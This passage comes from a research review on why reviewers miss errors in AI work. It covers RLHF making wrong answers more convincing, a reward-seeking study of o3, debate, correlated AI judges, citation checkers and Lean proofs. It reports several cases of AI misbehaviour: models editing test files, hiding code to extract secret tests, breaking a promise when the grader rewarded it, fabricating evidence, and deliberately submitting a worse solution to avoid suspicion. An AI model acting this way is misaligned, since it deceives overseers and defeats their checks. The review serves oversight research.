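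They then hired 35 people for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They hired 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering for the programming task. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

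| Setting | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness barely improved. Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase in false acceptance. In the first setting, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

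Evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for at least 71% of evaluators in every setting, so the result was not caused by a few gullible people.

The evaluators' explanations of their decisions suggest why they did worse. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence. Before RLHF, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or supported the wrong answer, but afterwards it was more convincing. Once, the trained model made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which a reader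 could notice without consulting the passage. The trained model argued consistently, and its fallacies were subtler.

The trained model's faulty programs often passed every test that evaluators wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. They were also harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. One such program passed all three of an evaluator's tests but only 32.6% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests, but its layout was clear enough for the evaluator to see the missing condition without running it.

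To test whether the imperfect rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained the models on true correctness and had people evaluate answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, and false acceptance rose much less. The reading model's explanations were often unconvincing because this reward ignored them, and evaluators tended to choose "not sure". The same kind of training had far less effect on evaluators when the reward didn't depend on human judgement, which supports the selection mechanism.

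Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors from the model's internal activity. The method did little better than guessing, although it had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

The experiment probably overestimates how easily a careful expert would be misled. Few people can read a 5,000-token passage in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely partly on the model's argument. They were competent readers and programmers but not specialists, and Wen and colleagues did not test more expert evaluators. The models were also far smaller than today's leading ones, which might make fewer errors but produce more convincing arguments for them.

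### Did the model have a chance to be right?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The software also cut each passage off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. An AI model that compared the full and shortened passages rated 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question.

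The model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it. But the model could still learn to sound convincing. This is close to the version of the illustrative example in which a hard-to-catch error replaces every caught one.

Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result depended on more than the missing text.

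Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators don't see everything either. This is a reasonable defence of the reward model, since many raters do judge an answer without opening its source. It is a weaker defence of the shortened passages, because developers have good reason not to train a model on questions it has no way to answer.

The critique does not refute all of the evidence. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. In the programming task, the software cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions, although a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. The people in the original study did accept more wrong answers. The study's results show that training can make errors more convincing when a model has little chance to learn the right answer,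 but they are a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF does so.

Even if training makes an AI's errors more convincing, people can still accept fewer of them overall if the AI makes fewer errors. In the corrected experiment, wrong answers fell from 51 to 28 per hundred. Nobody has measured how convincing the remaining errors were, but if people had accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards, as in the original study, the number of accepted errors would have fallen from about 24 to 20 per hundred answers. People would have had to accept about 85% of wrong answers after training for that number to stay the same.

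Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general mechanism. They note that training on feedback from users rather than paid raters has already led commercial systems to mislead people. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides further evidence that approval and honesty can diverge. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In one benchmark, empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements all became more frequent. These measurements concern the language itself, so they don't show whether a reviewer looking for errors would have found fewer.

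### Rewards that don't depend on a rater's impression

Developers can also reward a model for passing automatic tests or producing a proof that software can verify. An invented statistic or a confident tone doesn't help a program pass its tests. Shapira and colleagues argue that if such a reward still favours bad outputs, the developer has specified the check badly. They argue that a reward learned from people's preferences, however, will reproduce their biases even when everything works as intended.

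A badly specified check can still reward hidden errors. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reward was a pair of tests, and the model learned to write programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones. More thorough tests would have removed much of that incentive. Proof-checking software is stricter because it rejects any invalid step, but someone still has to check that the formal statement is the one they wanted to prove.

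A model may also interfere with the tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained by rewarding code that passed its tests. Both models learned to edit the test files. The paper also cites an evaluation by METR, a group that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to extract information about a secret set of tests.

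Tests and proofs also cover only part of what people ask AI systems to do. For example, a developer could use software to penalise invented court cases, but it would be much harder to penalise unfair descriptions of real ones that way.

### Learning what the grader wants

Selection can make errors harder to catch even if the model has no notion of who is judging it. A model might also learn to work out what its grader (the process that scores its outputs) rewards, and act accordingly. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the AI safety group Apollo Research, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to observe because a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

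The researchers therefore made them disagree. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference in behaviour:

gap = (rate of the style when the grader wants it and users don't) − (rate when users want it and the grader doesn't)

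Reversing both preferences matters because, if the documents had mentioned only the grader, a model might have assumed that users wanted the same style and adopted it for their sake.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different stages of a training run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. The tests used harmless choices of coding style, with the grader on one side and users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law on the other. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the gap between those two changed comparatively little.

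They then tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
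| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

The method's results were also mostly correct when the researchers knew what to expect. They trained three other models to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership, and the gaps usually favoured the intended party, though less reliably for the model trained to please users. One of Redwood's test-editing models had an average gap of 86 points in favour of the grader on one style choice, up from 33 before that training. For the other, the gap rose only from 2 to 15.

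This evidence is limited to a single training run and mostly to short programming tasks, and the versions of o3 tested were not the one OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents repeatedly before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in another model might only mean that the documents failed to change its beliefs. The training run also focused on abilities, and its grading was not simply human approval. The results therefore suggest that replacing human raters with automatic graders doesn't by itself stop a model from learning to tailor its behavior to whatever scores it.

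The study did not measure whether people could catch the model's errors. But if a model behaves honestly mainly where it expects a grader to reward honesty, reviewers cannot reliably judge its unchecked work from its checked work. Some models also recognise such experiments, and one sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that choice.

Højmark and colleagues cite a more direct attempt to avoid detection, described in Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. After gaining unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task, the model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

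*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the research by the same team, recommends that developers test for reward-seeking throughout training as well as after release. Penalising the bad behaviour that graders find may not remove it, because a model can learn what graders check for and keep the same aim.

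## Can AI help a human reviewer find the errors?

AI can help a reviewer by listing a document's possible faults, which gives the reviewer specific places to look, and by doing some of the source checks itself. This should help most with choosing which claims to check and then checking them, the two steps at which reviewers seem to miss most fabrications.

At OpenAI, William Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that critiques written by a language model helped people find flaws in summaries, and Nat McAleese and colleagues reported a similar benefit in 2024 for computer code written by a model. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes in its summary of this research that the AI critics sometimes invented problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models wrote better critiques but that their own work was harder to criticise,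 so a better critic doesn't guarantee easier review.

### How much do AI reviewers find?

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, applied the planted-error method to AI reviewers. Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and had them reviewed by versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and by two commercial review tools. The first set of errors was too easy, so Litvak made some of them subtler by deleting information. In one paper, for example, the deleted sentence explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

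The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the errors and the worst, a tool called Reviewer3, found 30. All the systems together found 93. The BMJ's reviewers found only about a third of the major errors in their test papers, but the papers and errors were different, so the results aren't directly comparable.

All seven errors that no system found were omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted a statement that all measures and exclusions had been reported. Without it, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked. An omission leaves nothing odd on the page, so a reviewer has to know what should be there to notice the gap.

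Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and found about seven planted errors in each. Some of its other comments may have been right, because the original papers had faults too, but someone has to read them all to find out. Reading 51 comments at a minute each would take almost half the time that BMJ reviewers spent on a whole review. Pooling comments from several systems adds to the reading, since the eleven systems in Litvak's main comparison made 3,641 comments, although many presumably repeated each other.

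Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied how often such comments are right in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence.

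On a combined measure of the three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as that reviewer. But the models made more incorrect criticisms than that reviewer did, including some about problems the papers didn't have. Most of the incorrect criticisms occurred because the model lacked knowledge of a subfield's conventions, lost track of material in a long paper and its supplements, or exaggerated a minor issue.

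The comparison probably makes the models look somewhat better than they are. Kim and colleagues limited them to five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers made almost nine on average and may have included more trivial ones. But a limit like this makes an AI review quicker to check.

The models could open each paper's code and supplementary files as well as its text. One model found that a program passed a matrix to a standard solver without safeguards, and showed that this step crashed on an awkward matrix. Kim and colleagues point out that human reviewers often skip such checks because they lack time.

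AI reviewers may be less useful for judgements that nobody can settle by looking something up. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. It used 92 pairs, all of which were cases where the researchers felt confident in their preference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts.

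With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is weak evidence of skill. The test measures agreement with people's preferences, so a low score doesn't show that a model would miss a factual error. But it does suggest that a reviewer shouldn't let a model decide which research is worth reading.

### Sending fewer wrong solutions to the expert

AI can produce work faster than experts can check it. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) used groups of AI agents to research optimisation theory and physical science, and within weeks had more results than they think they could fully review in months. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists, in which 46% of those who saved time by using AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

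One response is to let AI decide which solutions an expert should read. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, assume that correct solutions to hard problems are rare and valuable, so a filter must seldom discard one. They therefore set a limit on false alarms, such as 5% of correct solutions, and try to reject as many wrong solutions as possible within it. If v is the share of solutions that are correct, D the filter's detection rate and A its false alarm rate, then:

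solutions read per correct one kept = 1 + (1 − v)(1 − D) / [v(1 − A)]

A simple way to filter solutions is to have a model judge several times whether each one is correct, then count the votes. In tests by Nie and colleagues, extra votes soon stopped helping. Their own method, OSVerify, uses a proposer and a validator. The proposer looks for possible errors in the whole solution, then in each half, then in smaller and smaller pieces. The validator sees the full solution with one proposed error at a time, and judges repeatedly whether that error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. OSVerify rejects the solution if the validator confirms any one error often enough.

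The method assumes that checking a specific accusation is easier than finding a fault. The table shows results for competition maths problems with a 5% limit on false alarms. The last column assumes, for illustration, that one solution in 20 is correct.

| Filter | Wrong solutions rejected | Solutions read per correct one kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20 |
| Voting | 38.4% | 13.3 |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 6.9 |
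| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 89.6% | 3.1 |

Across Nie and colleagues' benchmarks, OSVerify left experts with 46% fewer wrong solutions to read than voting did, or 57% fewer with the trained validator. The gains were smaller on research-level problems. The researchers also ran the method on 11 preprints from OpenAI and, in every one, found mistakes that OpenAI's own models had overlooked.

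The 5% limit applied to the test problems themselves, and Nie and colleagues largely set aside how to choose a threshold that will meet it on new problems. The AI couldn't find or confirm the errors in the wrong solutions that get through, and an expert may also find those errors harder to spot. The expert will read fewer wrong solutions but may accept a larger share of them.

### When two checkers miss the same errors

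As with human readers, a second AI checker adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If two checkers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the false items, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both checkers always miss the same items. Two checkers that each miss 20% of items will both miss 4% if their misses are independent, but 12% (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16) if the correlation is 0.5.

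| Each checker misses | Both miss, ρ = 0 | Both miss, ρ = 0.25 | Both miss, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 8% | 12% |
| 10% | 1% | 3.3% | 5.5% |

Halving the correlation between the checkers' misses lowers the joint miss rate from 12% to 8%, while halving each checker's own miss rate lowers it to 5.5%. A more accurate checker can therefore be more useful than one whose misses overlap less with the other's.

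Gorbett and colleagues found the same pattern when pairs of models judged the same claims. They tested 15 models from five families (a family might be one developer's models, for example). Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. These figures come from one method of reading a model's verdict from its internal activity. With another method, mixing families made the result slightly worse (8.9% against 8.4%). The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

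Shared errors are hard to notice because two models that agree may both be right or both be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial test that needs no answer key. For example, both models can be asked whether 61 is larger than 72, and separately whether it is smaller. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the test misses their shared error. So the test gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors, and it is least useful for models that rarely contradict themselves.

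The finding that nine AI judges are worth about two independent votes comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. There were 1,000 pairs of sentences, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. For k judges, the number of effective votes is:

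effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. The denominator is the design effect that Stevenson uses for clustered samples, with judges in place of animals. Adding more judges with the same average correlation can't raise the result above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli calculates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number was less than one. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

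Some of these shared errors may not be real errors. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagreed, and the models may have agreed on a reasonable minority reading. But the number of effective votes was also about two on a different task, choosing the better of two AI answers.

Litvak's results show the same dependence. If the eleven systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about 0.015%, yet all eleven missed the same seven errors out of 100.

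More accurate AI judges can have more strongly correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, on 400 comparisons. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Mistakes in the benchmark's answer key may explain part of the correlation, because judges that answer those questions correctly will all seem to make the same error.

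Their majority vote was still right 93.3% of the time. A panel of eleven stronger and weaker models had 3.8 effective votes but was right only 91.5% of the time. The number of effective votes indicates how much to trust agreement among the judges, but it doesn't show which panel is most accurate.

The first AI critic may add more to a human reviewer's work than the next few will. Kim and colleagues found that no human reviewer had raised about 26% of the issues that AI reviewers raised. But criticisms from two AI reviewers overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two human reviewers, so a panel of AI reviewers would probably bring a narrower range of views than a panel of people.

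### How debate works

An AI critic may have no particular reason to find the decisive flaw. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, tries to give it one by making two AI systems compete. A typical debate has five steps:

1. Each system receives one of two opposing answers to defend.
2. Both write an opening argument.
3. In later rounds, each reads the other's earlier arguments and responds.
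4. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks an answer.
5. If developers are using the debate for training, the winner receives the higher reward.

The judge only has to assess the flaws the opponent points out. If a debater cites an invented paper, for example, the opponent can say it doesn't exist and the judge can look it up. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, honest arguments should usually win, and training should make the systems more honest.

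Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for a single answer that may be right or wrong. Consultancy resembles ordinary RLHF, where a rater sees only the model's own case for its output.

Early results were mixed. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between language models also helped people and weaker models in that situation. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found less consistent benefits when the judge could see everything the debaters could. Some of the earlier gains may therefore have come from debaters quoting the hidden text rather than exposing errors.

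### Debate with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges who knew little about the subject and had no text to retrieve. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technical development, such as whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s (it had). Some then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while others questioned a single copy that defended one of the statements. All the judges then chose again.

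| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Correct before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Correct after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence (0–100) | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

Consultancy made people much more confident but no more accurate. Accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount after debate, but the debate group had more room to improve because it started below the 50% expected from guessing. With so few participants, its final accuracy of 57.6% is not reliably better than guessing or than the consultancy group's 48.8%. The way people changed their answers is stronger evidence that debate helped. In the debate group, almost five people switched to the right answer for each one who switched to the wrong answer. In the consultancy group, slightly more people switched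 to the wrong answer than to the right one.

Combining judges' votes helped. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. In another experiment, participants discussed their answers after a debate, but accuracy stayed at about 63%.

### Debate with AI judges

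Carro and colleagues found that debate did not consistently help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models had probably learned many of the facts in training, so they had less to gain from debate than people did.

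Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps an AI judge. They wanted to know whether debate produces better labels for training, though they did not train a model. In their version, one model writes a solution, and a critic agrees or disagrees with it and argues why. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, with five pairings of a stronger debater and a weaker judge.

Debate produced better labels than consultancy in three of the five pairings, where the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower. In all three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge. These judges also did less checking of their own once they had a critique to read, which resembles automation bias in people. In one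 pairing, the share of correct verdicts that the judge had checked fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one.

These conditions are a hypothesis, because they rest on only five pairings. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds changed few verdicts. A single independent critique may therefore provide most of the benefit of a full debate with less effort.

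More rounds may still matter if the debaters learn from the judge's decisions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style maths problems with a weaker AI model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and the judge's approval rose while the share of correct answers fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed about the same for much longer.

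Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The gain from debate is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak. This matters for tasks without an answer key, where developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so don't know when to stop training.

The method worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critiques. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they can also stop a critic from explaining a complicated flaw. The judge was an AI model throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what a critic would learn to exploit in a person.

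### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate could fail even with a careful judge if neither debater can locate the flaw in a false argument. Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but have no feasible way to find the bad step. Every step the judge examines looks sound, so the dishonest debater wins. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. As in a plausible fabrication, each detail looks right, but here a source check may not help because the honest debater can't say what to check.

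In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a reply called prover-estimator debate. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then challenges one estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until it reaches something the judge can check.

The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw. If it estimates that one of the 1,000 steps is wrong but can't tell which, it can give each step a 99.9% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument no longer establishes its conclusion. If the prover can't locate the bad step either, it can't show that any of these estimates is badly wrong.

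The same reply would defeat a correct argument of this kind. Even if all 1,000 steps were correct, the estimator could give each a 99.9% chance of being true, and the prover could show only that any one estimate was 0.1 percentage points too low. The guarantee therefore requires that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. An argument with several independent lines of support can meet this condition, but a long proof in which every step is essential may not.

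## Which checks catch what reading misses?

Some checks don't depend on how convincing a document seems to its reader. They repair different failures, and each lets something through.

| Check | Failure it repairs | Main cost | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up citations | Nobody checks whether a source exists | Sorting out false alarms | Real sources, misdescribed |
| Asking an outside record holder | The author supplies the evidence | Delay, and finding an independent party | False or careless replies |
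| Checking a proof by computer | Readers accept a faulty step | Translating the proof into code | Proofs of a different statement |
| Giving reviewers a checklist | Reviewers overlook routine items | Training and more false alarms | Complete but invented details |
| Planting known errors | Nobody knows how much reviewers miss | Creating and removing the errors | Real errors unlike the planted ones |
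| Examining the responsible staff | People approve work they don't understand | Expert auditors with inside access | Mistakes that staff and auditors share |
| Repeating random checks | Reviewers choose what to check by impression | Often a very large number of checks | Claims that nobody can test this way |

### Looking up sources

A citation lookup compares a reference with an index of real publications or court cases, so it can expose an invented source however plausible it seems. Because it matches only names, titles and page numbers, it can't detect a false description of a real source's contents.

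In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested how well AI can find different citation errors. They planted five kinds of error, mostly in excerpts from US appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and let GPT-5 search legal databases and the web.

| Planted error | What a checker needs | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | An index | 100% |
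| The citation leads to a different case | An index | 97.1% |
| The brief misdescribes the case | The decision | 84.0% |
| The quotation is inaccurate | The decision | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | The official page numbers | 18.2% |

GPT-5 missed most of the wrong page numbers because free databases often leave out the official ones. But it found more than ten genuine mistakes in the briefs, such as a volume number of 216 that should have been 276.

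Some misdescriptions of court decisions are hard to disprove even with the decision open. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) presents a test set of 3,396 claims about court decisions, including some with an added detail, such as a plausible prison sentence that the decision never mentions. No sentence in the decision contradicts the added detail, so a reader may have to go through the whole decision to be sure the detail isn't there. An accurate description can also mislead if a later court has overturned the case. Hicks notes that checking this requires a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each decision.

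In November 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, made human review mandatory for all filings that use AI, according to *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026). Lawyers already had a duty to check their citations, so the rule will help only if it leads more of them to look up the cases they cite.

Conferences have started looking up references themselves. In 2026, ACL, one of the language-processing conferences that Sakai and colleagues audited, rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted. Software flagged doubtful references in the final versions, and senior organisers confirmed that the cited works didn't exist. EMNLP will check every reference in every submission, according to GPTZero, which supplies the software and published the list of invented references in NeurIPS papers. Senior organisers will verify whatever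 the software flags.

That last step is essential. Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five lookup tools on 104 references, 33 of which had problems, in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*. RefChecker flagged 32 of the 33 but also 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, 20, but missed 15 of the bad references. If RefChecker had the same error rates on 1,000 references, 10 of them invented, it would flag nearly all 10 along with about 500 sound ones. Checking only the flagged references would halve the manual work, but almost every flag would be a false alarm. These rates may differ elsewhere, because the study's references came from only three documents and some of the problems were wrong details rather than invented papers.

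### Asking someone who keeps independent records

Asking the bank directly would have exposed the forged letter at Parmalat, if the auditor had found the bank's address independently. A false reply from the third party itself can still deceive the auditor, as it did at Wirecard. A true reply also covers only what the auditor asked. A bank can confirm that an account holds €10 million without mentioning that the company borrowed the money the day before.

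*A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* (Spinellis, 2026) suggests a similar check for academic papers. Authors would get the official record of each cited work from the agency that registered its DOI and attach it to their paper. Editors' software would then compare it with the agency's copy. References without a DOI would still need a manual check.

Spinellis acknowledges that looking up titles can't show whether a source supports the claim, and would prefer papers to cite fewer works, each relevant to a specific claim. That could leave reviewers time for a more demanding check. In the time it takes to look up 39 titles at a minute each, a reviewer could spend almost ten minutes reading each of the four most important sources.

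### Proofs that a computer checks

In 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", or become infinite, in finite time. It published a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its axioms or results already proved.

A reader can therefore accept the theorem without following the argument. The reader still has to read the formal statement and its definitions, and confirm that the code adds no axioms and contains no "sorry", the word that tells Lean to skip a missing proof. The reliability of the proof's author doesn't matter either. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) points out that a mistake in finding a proof can make the check fail but can't make a false statement pass.

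Before Lean can check a proof, a person or an AI system must write the whole argument in code. OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, but only about 42% of their main results had Lean versions.

The Lean code also doesn't show that the written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found they differ in places. In one lemma, the written proof bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean result needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker. The theorem still holds, and Bastounis and colleagues don't say the written lemma is wrong. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the written lemma can't rely on the Lean code to confirm it.

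In a simpler example, Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, but the proof used the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0. When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the code. Someone who saw only that the code had passed might conclude that the original proof was sound.

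### Is the checked statement the one the author meant?

Eigner and colleagues distinguish between the claim an author states, the artefact a computer runs, and the verdict the computer reports. A reliable tool ensures that the verdict is right about the artefact, but not that the artefact matches the claim. Citation lookup has the same gap because the software checks only a case's name and number, while the claim is that the case supports an argument.

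One example is the claim that the largest value of xe⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679. Two mathematical programs, Lean and Wolfram Language, disproved the claim when 0.37 was treated as exact and proved it when 0.37 was treated as rounded. Each program took less than a minute, but only the claim's author can say which meaning was intended.

To look for mismatches between a claim and the artefacts meant to test it, Eigner and colleagues propose fixing the claim's exact wording before any tool runs. An auditor then translates each artefact back into plain language and compares it with the claim. The auditor also changes one assumption at a time and reruns the check. If the check still passes without an assumption the claim depends on, the artefact probably tests something other than the claim.

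Using several tools doesn't remove the need for this audit, because an AI system that misreads a claim may repeat the mistake in the code for each tool. The audit also can't be fully automatic. Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. Software can still translate many texts correctly. Eigner and colleagues haven't measured how often their audit finds mismatches or run it on their own example.

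### Giving reviewers specific questions

A checklist can make reviewers check things they would otherwise skip. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial. After online training, each assessed one manuscript with COBPeer, a tool that breaks a standard reporting checklist into specific questions. They had up to 30 minutes, but nobody monitored the time.

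The tool covered eight kinds of information, such as how the trial assigned patients to treatments and what harms occurred. It also included a check of whether the main outcome matched the one the researchers had registered. Chauvin and colleagues compared the answers with the combined reports of the journal's reviewers, using the judgement of experienced specialists as the standard.

| | Junior researchers with COBPeer | Usual review |
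|---|---|---|
| Items judged correctly, out of nine | 6.39 | 5.03 |
| Incomplete reporting detected | 86% | 20% |
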